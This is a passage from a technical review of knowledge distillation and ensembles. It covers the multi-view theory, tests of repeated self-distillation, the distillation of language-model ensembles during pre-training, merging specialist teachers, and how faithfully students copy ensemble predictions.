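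Another experiment tested whether the ensemble does better simply because it is ten times as large, by adding the outputs of ten networks and training the sum as one model. For ResNet-28-2, the jointly trained model reached 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.4% for a single network and 81.1% for the ensemble. The four-feature example suggests that this happens because, once any part of the sum has learned v₁, the whole model classifies most of class 1 correctly and the gradient vanishes for all ten networks at once. For the linear models, by contrast, joint training beat the ensemble wherever there was enough memory to run it.

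As a further control, Allen-Zhu and Li built an ensemble of distilled students by training ten networks on the original ensemble's soft labels and averaging them.

| Design | Original networks: average → ensemble | Distilled students: average → ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% → 81.1% | 78.9% → 80.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% → 76.9% | 73.6% → 75.6% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% → 84.7% | 83.8% → 84.9% |

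Across all six designs, the ensemble of students beat the original ensemble three times, but never by more than 0.2 points. Averaging students adds much less than averaging ordinary networks, which suggests that the students differ less from one another. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from this that each student has learned most of the ensemble's features. Not every student learned all of them, because averaging still added 0.7 to 2.1 points. If every student had learned every feature, as in the theorem, averaging would have added practically nothing.

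The theory also implies that ensembling should not help on data without multiple views. On synthetic data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, it probably helped a little, but much less than the three to five points gained on CIFAR-100. In one setting, the best of ten single networks scored 92.1% and the ensemble scored 91.7%. With standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point between seeds, the best of ten would typically be about 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average, so the ensemble probably beat a typical member.

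To look for multiple views in real photographs, Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of the first of three blocks in a pre-trained ResNet-28-4, split its 64 channels into eight groups and trained a separate network on each group. A single network's accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 76.9%, and the ensemble's only from 82.6% to 82.2%, so the photographs evidently contain a lot of redundant information. But the experiment withheld most of the channels from each network, so it is weaker evidence that a network with access to all of them ignores some.

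### How much the random seed changes

*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) supports the idea that different starting weights matter, at least for networks trained from scratch. In its experiments, ensembles of networks with different starting weights were more accurate than ensembles made by interpolating between networks that started from the same weights.

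The seed matters less when training begins from a shared pre-trained network. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compares the visual concepts in classifiers fine-tuned on photographs of birds. Similarity was about 0.89 between classifiers with different fine-tuning seeds and about 0.80 between those with different pre-training methods. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which small trainable additions to a pre-trained network learned to predict brain activity. Fifteen seeds produced nearly the same function, and averaging them gained almost nothing. The seed-specific part of each prediction had a correlation of −0.003 with the measured brain activity. In such cases, a student can gain little from an ensemble whose members differ only in seed.

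Whether single networks miss features also affects how they handle unfamiliar images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a comparison by Zhang and Bottou in which an ensemble of small networks performed about as well as one larger network on familiar data but much better on data from other sources. The review concludes that ordinary training leaves some features unlearned. It also cites Abe and colleagues, who argue against this view that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data mostly follows from its performance on familiar data.

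### Objections from repeated self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* that self-distillation helps even when the teacher is well trained, so poorly trained teachers in earlier studies can't be the only reason it works. Their ResNet18, trained with strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), reached 78.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and its self-distilled student reached 80.7%.

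They then tested the multi-view account with repeated self-distillation. If a student adds the features from its own seed to those of its teacher, a second student trained on the first should add more, and so on. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and with VGG16, an older design without shortcut connections. The table shows their results with a weight of 0.2 on the correct labels.

| Network | Strong augmentation | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
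|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | no | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | no | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| VGG16 | yes | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

Pham and colleagues tested self-distillation in twelve settings, and accuracy rose in every round in only two of them, both with ResNet18 and strong augmentation. They conclude that the multi-view hypothesis may not be enough to explain self-distillation.

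The lack of further improvement is weaker evidence against Allen-Zhu and Li's theory than it looks. With two equally likely features per class, each round would halve the number of features still missing, and so halve the gain. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the next would be about 0.1, which is no larger than the variation between runs. Allen-Zhu and Li had already noted that further rounds add very little. The decline in accuracy is harder to reconcile with their theory, because a student that keeps its teacher's features and adds its own should not get worse. Accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings without strong augmentation, by about 0.2 points in five of them.

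*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) offers a possible reason from linear regression, where each round of self-training removes some noise but also loses some signal. It conjectures that deep networks behave the same way. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) likewise explains part of the benefit without any new features. A self-distilled student effectively averages the labels of similar examples, which can correct mislabelled ones. Label errors are unlikely to explain much of the gain on CIFAR, where Allen-Zhu and Li consider them almost absent.

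Pham and colleagues raise another objection. They distilled ensembles of two to nine networks and found that the student improved as the ensemble grew, but the ensemble was always more accurate. This contradicts the theorem, in which the student essentially matches the ensemble. It is consistent with the weaker claim that soft labels pass on some of the missing features, since a larger ensemble would have more of them to pass on. They also averaged the successive networks from repeated self-distillation and found this ensemble less accurate than one made of independently trained networks. The multi-view account predicts this, because a student that has copied its teacher adds little variety.

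Their explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and networks in flat minima have often been found to do better on new data. On CIFAR-10, students after one round were in flatter minima than their teachers, and later rounds brought no further flattening, which would fit the lack of further gains. But the students were also in flatter minima than networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks flat minima directly, and without strong augmentation those networks were more accurate (96.25% against at most 95.84% for a ResNet18 student). On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9% against 95.2%), even though its minimum was slightly sharper by both of their measures. Flatness therefore does not reliably predict which network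 is more accurate.

### Counting the features that networks learn

Much of the recent work on the multi-view theory extends it instead of testing it. For example, *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) builds on its proofs, and *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies it to networks that must withstand deliberately altered images.

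Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) examined its account of the data more directly in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 ResNet18 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and extracted the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer. They grouped directions that were strongly correlated across networks into 680 features, and could then record which networks had learned each feature and which images contained it.

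In the multi-view theory, the easy images are those that contain all the features of their class. Jiang and colleagues instead found that the ensemble was more confident on images with fewer features. A few common features appeared in most networks, while many rare ones appeared in only some, and the images with low confidence contained more of the rare ones. They propose a model in which typical images contain a few common features and unusual images contain many rare ones. This model keeps the multi-view theory's idea that networks differ in which features they have learned, but contradicts its assumption that a network is equally likely to learn each feature.

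Their measure also differs from the theory's idea of a feature, because a direction of variation in a hidden layer need not be evidence for one class, and the common directions appeared in most classes. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn?*, applied the same method to CIFAR-100 and got the opposite result, with more features in the images that networks classified confidently. They suggest that telling apart similar classes, such as beavers and otters, takes several clues at once. The evidence against the theory on this point therefore depends on the data set.

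Kang and Kim also compared 20 ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 20 students of the same design, taught by the much larger ResNet-152. The students shared 170 features with the teachers and the ordinary networks shared only 96, so soft labels did change what the students learned. But the students used only about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for the ordinary networks and 59 for the teachers. Kang and Kim conclude that distillation removes rare features and makes the student rely on widely useful ones, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory it adds features.

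Some of the benefit may not require a teacher. Kang and Kim trained networks on soft labels made from each network's own record of which classes it confused, with one label per class instead of one per image. With the same number of training epochs, this raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 75.9% to 76.9%. It added at most 0.3 points for two larger ResNets and slightly lowered the accuracy of a fourth network. Similarity between classes seems to explain only part of the benefit of soft labels.

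The teachers in Kang and Kim's experiment were single large networks, each of which may already have relied on a compact set of features. An ensemble combines the features of several networks, so its student might gain features, whereas Kang and Kim's students lost them. Researchers could test this by applying the same method to an ensemble of small networks and a student the same size as each of them.

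## An ensemble of language models distilled during pre-training

A language model is also a classifier, since it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ensemble of language models learns more from a limited amount of text than one large model, and whether a single small model can keep the benefit. They cite estimates that the computing power used for pre-training, the main stage of training on general text, grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3% a year. They therefore fixed the amount of text and set no limit on computation.

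The researchers used 200 million tokens of web text and, in most experiments, models with 300 million parameters. A common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter would give a model of that size 6 billion tokens. They judged models mainly by validation loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct next token on held-out text from the same source. At a loss of 3.57, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is 2.8%. At a loss of 3.32, it is 3.6%.

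### Several small models against one large one

With so little text, the usual ways of using more computation soon fail. Repeating the text too often made the models overfit, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, and a curve fitted to four sizes levelled off at 3.43, their estimate of the loss for a single model of unlimited size.

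They then trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged their raw scores. As the number of members, K, grew, the loss approached an estimated limit of 3.34, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/K. A single model had a loss of 3.57, so the loss for K members is about 3.34 + 0.23/K, or 3.42 for three. The three-member ensemble, with 900 million parameters in total, did beat the 3.43 limit.

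Both limits are extrapolations. Refitting the single-model curve with other random seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, well below the gap of 0.09, but Kim and colleagues advise treating such limits as rough estimates.

The best settings for a single model were not the best for an ensemble. Doubling the number of passes over the text and halving the weight decay raised each member's loss from 3.57 to 3.71, but lowered the estimated loss of an infinitely large ensemble from 3.34 to 3.27. If the gap between an ensemble's loss and this limit shrinks exactly as 1/K, where K is the number of members, the new settings would give the lower loss for ensembles of more than about three members. Kim and colleagues suggest that members which overfit more may learn more varied features, in line with the multi-view explanation. They also trained ten models jointly as one, which lowered the loss by only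 0.02 compared with a single model.

Averaging the members' weights would produce a single model with less compute than distillation, but it did not work here. The averaged models scored about 35% on three multiple-choice benchmarks where guessing gives 33%. Averaging did work for models that started from the same pre-trained model and continued training on mathematical text. Averaging the weights of eight such models produced one that scored 41.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.6% for the ensemble, so distillation would have added little.

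### Training the student on generated text

To distil the ensemble, Kim and colleagues followed three steps:

1. Train eight members on the real text, using the settings that suit an ensemble.
2. Have the teacher generate text without a prompt, at a temperature of 1.
3. Train a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of real and generated text.

The teacher generates its own transfer set, which avoids the shortage of extra inputs that limited earlier students. The student trained on 33.4 billion tokens, nine generated for every real one. It trained on the real text 16 times and on parts of the generated text up to three times.

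This method, called sequence-level distillation, gives the student less information per token than soft labels do, because generated text contains only the token that the teacher drew. With enough samples the target is the same, since a token with a probability of 0.3 appears in 30% of draws. But long passages almost never repeat, so the student usually sees only one draw after each. Kim and colleagues call their method a preliminary demonstration and expect other methods, such as training on the teacher's scores, to work better.

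The best single model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the student 3.36. By the authors' calculation, the student kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the computation per prediction. The student matched an ensemble of four and beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The gap of 0.04 between the student and the full ensemble is about five times the standard deviation between training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

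The eight members and the student together processed about 87 billion tokens in training, 26 times as many as the best single model, and generating the text took further computation. Such a method makes sense only if text is much scarcer than computing power, or if the student will be used enough to justify the extra computation.

Much of the improvement again came without an ensemble. Distilling a single member with a loss of 3.71 into a new model of the same design reduced the loss to 3.43. The new model's improvement over the best single model was two thirds of the ensemble student's, at the low end of the 66% to 89% found on CIFAR-100. This improvement depended on training with real text. With 6.7 billion training tokens, the self-distilled model's loss was 3.44 when half the tokens were real and 4.07 when all were generated.

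Kim and colleagues follow Allen-Zhu and Li in treating self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two. A real ensemble of two would reach roughly 3.46 to 3.49 according to the fitted curves, so the self-distilled model did slightly better than this account predicts.

The benchmark results are less even than the loss results. ARC-Easy and SciQ contain science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. Kim and colleagues report benchmark scores for ensembles of up to five members, although the student was distilled from an ensemble of eight.

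| Benchmark | One member | Ensemble of five | Student of the ensemble | Self-distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 44.4% | 49.3% | 48.4% | 46.7% |
| PIQA | 63.0% | 65.7% | 62.8% | 62.4% |
| SciQ | 68.1% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| Average | 58.5% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 60.5% |

On average, the student kept 82% of the five-member ensemble's gain over a single member. But it gained nothing on PIQA and more than the ensemble on SciQ. Each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.5 points, so the differences between benchmarks could be noise.

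Kim and colleagues did not report calibration error, though validation loss penalises confident mistakes. They also did not measure how much the eight members disagreed, or whether the student was less certain when the members disagreed. The validation text came from the same source as the training text, and the benchmarks measured only accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the student would recognise unfamiliar text as well as the ensemble might.

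### Text from the members or from their average

The ensemble's eight members can generate text together, using their averaged scores to choose each token, or each member can write whole passages alone. Kim and colleagues tried both and found that training on text from the individual members produced the better student. They don't report how large the difference was or explain it.

The two methods give the student different targets. If a randomly chosen member writes each passage, the probability of a passage x with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on is

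P_mix(x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(x₁) · p_m(x₂ | x₁) · …

If the members choose each token together, its probability is

p_avg(x_t | earlier tokens) ∝ exp( (1/M) Σ_m log p_m(x_t | earlier tokens) )

Sampling a passage from a randomly chosen member gives a mixture over whole passages, while the averaged ensemble takes a geometric mean of the members' probabilities at each token. Suppose two members give three possible next tokens probabilities of (0.70, 0.01, 0.29) and (0.01, 0.70, 0.29). Sampling from a random member gives the tokens probabilities of 0.355, 0.355 and 0.29. The geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, gives 0.183, 0.183 and 0.634, so the averaged ensemble usually picks the third token, even though neither member rates it most likely.

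In the mixture, earlier tokens are also evidence of which member wrote the passage. If the passage begins with the first token, the first member is 70 times as likely as the second to have written it, so a perfect student would follow the first member's predictions almost entirely for the rest of the passage. The earlier result, that training on each member in turn is the same as training on their average, holds when every member labels the same inputs. It does not apply here because each member also writes the inputs.

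The members' text was the better target in practice, although in theory it looks worse than the averaged ensemble. The mixture's probability for a document is the average of the members' probabilities, so a perfect copy of the mixture would predict each document no better than the best member for that document. The members have an average loss of about 3.71, while a perfect copy of the averaged ensemble would have a loss of 3.32. The student trained on the members' text reached 3.36, so it cannot simply have been a good copy of the mixture.

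One possible explanation, which is an inference and not a finding of the paper, is that the student could not identify which member had generated a passage. Its best predictions would then be spread across all the members at every token, much as in a real ensemble. Text from the averaged ensemble might also leave out patterns that only one member had learned, because the geometric mean favours tokens to which every member gives a reasonable probability. In a related comparison, the ensemble's student did best with nine parts of generated text to one of real text, while the self-distilled model did best with three parts to one. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater diversity of the ensemble's text.

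*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) gives another case in which a student departed from its teachers' averaged predictions. On a test of tracking things described in a text, the student, a small language model, scored 37.1 and the ensemble of its two teachers scored 25.2. With a larger training set, the ensemble did better than the student, so the student's advantage is not general.

Blakeney, Forde and colleagues (2022) had earlier compared random teachers with averaged ones in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, though their aim was to reuse models left over from trying out training settings. They trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with a pool of five teachers of the same design. Averaging teachers means running all of them at every training step, so they also tried drawing one at random each time. This gave similar gains, and the student reached the accuracy of their best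 ordinary network 1.85 times as fast.

The similar results are expected mathematically. Blakeney and colleagues matched raw scores using squared error, and for that loss, as for the KL divergence, a randomly chosen teacher gives the same gradient on average as the whole pool, with more noise. All the teachers also saw the same images. The experiment therefore supports random sampling as a way to save computation, but does not explain why text from individual language models should teach better than text from their average. Blakeney and colleagues also trained language models, but did not have enough memory to extend the multi-teacher test to them.

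### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) combined several self-distilled models into an ensemble. With few members, it outperformed an ensemble of ordinary models, but the estimated limits were almost the same, at 3.32 and 3.31. The researchers take this as support for the idea that self-distillation compresses a two-member ensemble into one model. If so, self-distillation lets an ensemble approach its limit with fewer members but doesn't lower that limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's ensembles of distilled image classifiers showed much the same pattern.

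The limit for an ensemble did fall, by at least 0.12, when an outside model paraphrased the training documents. The outside model had 8 billion parameters and had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from that extra text. The authors argue that it cannot explain all of the improvement, partly because a student five times as large benefited even more.

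A larger run used distillation to improve the members of an ensemble instead of replacing it. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens and saved a copy after every two passes over the text. After a warm-up, each new copy learned from both the real text and the soft labels of the copy before it. Two such runs produced 128 models, whose weighted average had a loss of 3.003. Eight independently trained models reached 3.048 with the same total number of passes over the text. Mandal and colleagues did not compress the 128 models into one, so the gain still depends on running many models for each prediction.

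When computation is limited too, the best number of members depends on how much is available. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted a formula that includes model size, the number of passes over the text and the number of members. For 100 million tokens, the formula gives a single model as the best choice up to about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Beyond that, a growing share of the computation should go to extra members. At 10²⁰ operations, their recipe reached a loss just under 3.20, compared with 3.35 for the best result of an earlier recipe without ensembles. Better training settings account for part of that difference. Baron and colleagues report these results for ensembles, with no distilled student, so a developer would still have to run every member.

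*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a single model trained on text generated by a majority-vote ensemble can keep the ensemble's error rate, given enough unlabelled prompts.

### Merging specialists

Several developers of large models now distil a group of specialist teachers into one student after pre-training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then combined them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve.

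The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) proposed the method and called it multi-teacher on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means the student learns from text it generates itself. The student answers a prompt, the specialist for that subject assigns probabilities to the tokens in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This gives the student feedback on situations its own mistakes lead to, which a teacher's text might never include.

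The loss is usually the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), where q is the student and p the teacher. It penalises the student heavily for producing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but hardly at all for leaving out text to which the teacher assigns high probability. If the teacher gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the student always gives the first, the reverse divergence is 0.69, while the ordinary divergence used in plain distillation, KL(p ‖ q), is infinite. A student trained this way could therefore become more confident than its teacher, which is a reason to measure its calibration separately.

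These systems do not average their teachers. Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to one specialist, so the computation spent on teachers does not grow with their number. Drawing one teacher at random would save as much computation, but Solar Open 2 chooses the teacher by subject. Since only one teacher responds to each prompt, the training target contains no disagreement between teachers for the student to preserve or lose. The developers aim to keep each specialist's skill, and *MOPD* (2026) reports that a merged model with 309 billion parameters matched or exceeded the relevant specialist on most benchmarks.

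The developers also differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Motif 3's developers used only the probability the teacher gave to the token the student had written. DeepSeek-V4's developers used the teacher's full distribution over possible tokens. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that they did so because they considered the single-token method, which takes less computation, noisy and unstable.

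A teacher's origin can matter more than its strength. The mathematics specialist in *MOPD* had the same origin as the student. When *MOPD* replaced it with a stronger model from elsewhere in a smaller experiment, training became unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps. A student can also lose skills that none of its new teachers covers. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra dealt with this by using an earlier copy of the student as an additional teacher for those skills.

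## How closely the student copies the ensemble's predictions

Most of the experiments so far compared the student and the ensemble with the correct answers. Stanton and colleagues also compared them with each other, and found that a student often gives different answers from its ensemble even when the two are almost equally accurate. An ensemble's calibration and its uncertainty about unusual inputs both depend on its exact probabilities, so a student that copies those probabilities poorly may lose both.

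### Measuring fidelity

Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. The first is top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student and the teacher rank the same class first. The second is the average KL divergence that plain distillation minimises, but computed on test inputs.

Top-class agreement and KL divergence can give opposite impressions. If an ensemble gives two classes probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and the student gives (0.49, 0.51), they disagree about the top class, but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If the student gives (0.99, 0.01), they agree, but the divergence is 1.57 nats. A student that answered like this on every input would have perfect agreement but almost none of the ensemble's uncertainty.

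In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, Yaşar (2026) found a milder case with single ResNet teachers on CIFAR-10. Agreement was between 95.3% and 95.5% for every combination of teacher, student and method. But students trained to match the teacher's internal features had a divergence of 0.14 to 0.19, while those trained on its softened probabilities had 0.21 to 0.28. Yaşar took these measurements at the normal temperature of 1, and training at a raised temperature does not directly reward a match there.

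Agreement also depends on accuracy. A model that is right on 55% of inputs can agree at most 60% of the time with one that is right on 95%. Models that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree at least 70% of the time, even if neither learned from the other. To separate copying from accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained a control student in the same way on an unrelated teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. If the control student agrees with the original teacher almost as often as that teacher's own student does, most of the agreement between the original teacher and its student comes from both being accurate.

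### Near-perfect copies on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100

On an easy task, distillation produced a close copy. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, trained on only 200 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It classified 84% to 86% of the test images correctly. A student with the same architecture learned from the teacher's outputs on all 60,000 MNIST training images and up to 700,000 similar ones. With enough of these images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test set. Since the teacher misclassified at least 14% of the test images, the student must have copied most of its mistakes.

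The results on CIFAR-100 were much worse. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks, and the student was a single ResNet-56. With standard augmentation (random flips and crops) and a temperature of 4, the student and teacher agreed on 84.5% of test images. The best augmentation method raised this only to 86%. Students of unrelated ensembles often agreed with the original ensemble nearly as much. This control is less informative for ensembles than for single networks, because two ensembles of the same design tend to have similar average predictions. Still, it suggests that much of the agreement did not come from copying that particular ensemble.

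Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps with ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and with recurrent networks on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative.

| Data set | Networks in the teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% | 0.124 |
| IMDB | 3 | 81.8% | 81.1% | 89.8% | 0.064 |
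| IMDB | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% | 0.052 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 76.4% | 75.5% | 87.8% | 0.157 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 0.142 |

The five-member ImageNet ensemble and its student differed by only 1.1 points in accuracy, but they chose different classes for 11.6% of the images. The ImageNet student kept about 42% of its ensemble's gain over a single network, and the IMDB student kept 63%. On both data sets, students taught by a single network improved more than half as much as those taught by an ensemble.

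Larger ensembles were easier for the student to copy. Stanton and colleagues suggest this is because averaging more networks smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. On CIFAR-100, the student's agreement with the ensemble kept rising up to twelve members, but its accuracy barely improved beyond four members.

### Capacity, architecture and training inputs

Stanton and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that students fail to copy ensembles because one network is too small to represent the average of several. First, agreement was also low when the teacher was a single network with the same architecture as the student, which the student could certainly represent. Second, making the student larger helped little. Students with 56 layers copied ResNet-20 ensembles somewhat better than students with 20 layers did. For ResNet-56 ensembles, going from 56 layers to 110 improved the student's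 accuracy but not its fidelity. The second test is more relevant to ensembles, because nobody knows whether a single network can represent the average of five.

The problem also occurs outside ResNets. With five VGG-16 networks as the teacher and one as the student, agreement was at most 85% with every augmentation tested.

Another possible cause is that the student sees too few inputs. Many functions can match the teacher on 50,000 training images and still differ from it on other inputs. If this were the main problem, more varied inputs should fix it. Stanton and colleagues tried rotations, vertical flips, colour changes, synthetic images from a generative network, and mixup, which blends two images and uses the teacher's output for the blend as the label. Mixup with a temperature of 4 gave the 86% agreement mentioned above. Random noise and photographs of house numbers also gave the student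 more of the teacher's outputs to match, but made it worse on every measure.

Raising the temperature from 1 to 4 helped about as much as the better augmentation methods, without adding any inputs. The ResNet-56 networks assigned almost all the probability to one class for nearly every training image, so at a temperature of 1 their soft labels contained little information beyond the predicted class. At that temperature, a student distilled from three networks did no better than a student distilled from one.

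Reusing the teacher's training images could also be a mistake, as Ba and Caruana had warned. To test this, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained ensembles on one half, and distilled them using the same half, the other half or both. Students that learned from the unused half were more faithful and better calibrated than students that reused the ensemble's half, but less accurate. Using both halves gave the best results, but agreement with the ensemble still reached only about 85%.

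### Why training does not find a faithful student

These tests all measured agreement on new images. Stanton and colleagues then measured it on the transfer set. With standard augmentation, the student matched its teacher almost perfectly, but agreement fell as they added inputs. In self-distillation, where the student and its single teacher have the same design, adding 50,000 synthetic images lowered agreement to 95%. With rotations, vertical flips or colour changes, agreement was between 80% and 90%. With all three combined, it was only 60% in self-distillation.

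More inputs give the student more information about what the teacher does on new images, but they also make the training problem harder to solve. Students trained with the combined augmentation agreed with the teacher least on the transfer set, yet they agreed with it more on test images than students trained with some methods that were easier to fit.

To study this difficulty, Stanton and colleagues distilled a single ResNet-20 into an identical network on CIFAR-100. They replaced one type of internal layer so that two networks with the same weights would always give the same output. Copying the teacher's weights would therefore have given perfect agreement, but ordinary training did not achieve it. Agreement on the training images was 78.95% after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. The last 4,000 epochs added only about 2 points, so even if that rate held, reaching 100% would take tens of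 thousands more epochs. Adam, another common training algorithm, did worse than standard gradient descent.

They then started the student part of the way towards the solution. Its starting weights were

θ_start = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

where θ_teacher is the teacher's final weights and θ_random is a random set. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student ended in a different region of weight space from the teacher and disagreed with it on many images. With λ at 0.375, it reached the teacher's region and agreement rose to nearly 100%. Giving the student the weights from which the teacher itself had started did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from a random start.

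This experiment is strong evidence that a faithful student can exist even when training can't find it. The method is less useful as a remedy, because it needs weights that already solve the problem, and no such weights are known for a single network that must copy an ensemble. The experiment also used one small network as the teacher, so it does not rule out further loss from compressing several networks into one.

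### When a less faithful student is more accurate

A perfect copy of a teacher has exactly the teacher's accuracy. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) proves that, in a simple theoretical model, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has the teacher's error. A self-distilled student can therefore be more accurate than its teacher only if it copies imperfectly. When Stanton and colleagues self-distilled a ResNet-56, adding synthetic images made the student match its teacher more closely but lowered the student's accuracy.

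With an ensemble of three as the teacher, greater fidelity instead went with slightly higher accuracy. The ImageNet results help explain the difference. A student and its single teacher disagreed on 14.5% of the images, and the student was right more often on those, which gave it a lead of 0.5 points. A student and its five-member ensemble disagreed on 11.6%, and the ensemble was right more often on those, by 1.1 points. Disagreeing with the teacher can correct mistakes when the two are about equally accurate, but it usually adds mistakes when the teacher is better. Still, the most faithful student of an ensemble was not always the most accurate.

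*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared the student's and teacher's predictions on each input, across more than 25 combinations of data and networks. In most of them, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. The student's confidence was often even lower on images where the teacher's was low, and even higher on text where the teacher's was high. This happened even when the two networks had the same design, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

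Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, which learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, after training for a time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the pattern along a direction with strength λ (here an eigenvalue of the data, not the mixing weight above). A student that copies a teacher trained for a time T learns only

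(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

Suppose the teacher and student both train for a time of 3. The teacher learns 95% of a pattern of strength 1, and the student learns 90%. For a pattern of strength 0.1, the teacher learns 26% and the student 7%. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, ignoring them makes the student more accurate. An ensemble has already averaged out some of its members' noise, so its student probably gains less from ignoring weak patterns.

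The amount of data also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on a full data set and students of the same design on part or all of it. With 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, students reached 35.4% accuracy with hard labels and 60.8% with distillation. With all the images, the figures were 74.4% and 76.5%. The students that gained most from distillation also had the largest increase in agreement with the teacher, compared with a network trained on hard labels.

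Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the earlier conclusion, since their teachers were also single networks. But a teacher trained on ten times as many images as its student is not equal to it, so their finding fits the distinction between equal and better teachers. Agreement was still below 100% in every case.

### Fidelity and calibration

Stanton and colleagues found that, among students of ensembles, the one that copied the ensemble's predictions most closely was always the best calibrated, even when another was more accurate. This would be expected if students learn calibration from the ensemble's probabilities. Choosing a student by accuracy alone can therefore mean choosing a worse-calibrated one, as it would have in the experiment with two halves of CIFAR-100.

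A student can also get good probabilities from something other than copying the ensemble. Students trained with mixup at a temperature of 1 had a lower negative log-likelihood than their teacher ensembles, so they did better on this measure than a perfect copy would have. Mixup probably accounts for much of the difference, since the teachers were trained without it.

All these measurements used test images from the same source as the training images. They show that a faithful student's confidence is likely to be reliable on familiar inputs, but not how closely the student follows the ensemble on unfamiliar ones.

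### Longer training with identical inputs

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) reported a more optimistic result in *Knowledge distillation*. They treated distillation as matching two functions on as many points as possible, so they showed the teacher and the student exactly the same crop of each image, added points between images with mixup, and trained for far longer than usual. Many other researchers instead saved computation by recording the teacher's output once per image and reusing it while the student saw random crops.

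The main teacher was a very large ResNet with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, and the student was a ResNet-50. The table shows the student's accuracy after different lengths of training.

| Training method | 90 epochs | 1,200 epochs | 4,800 epochs | 9,600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, best setting | 76.59% | 78.15% | 76.59% | – |
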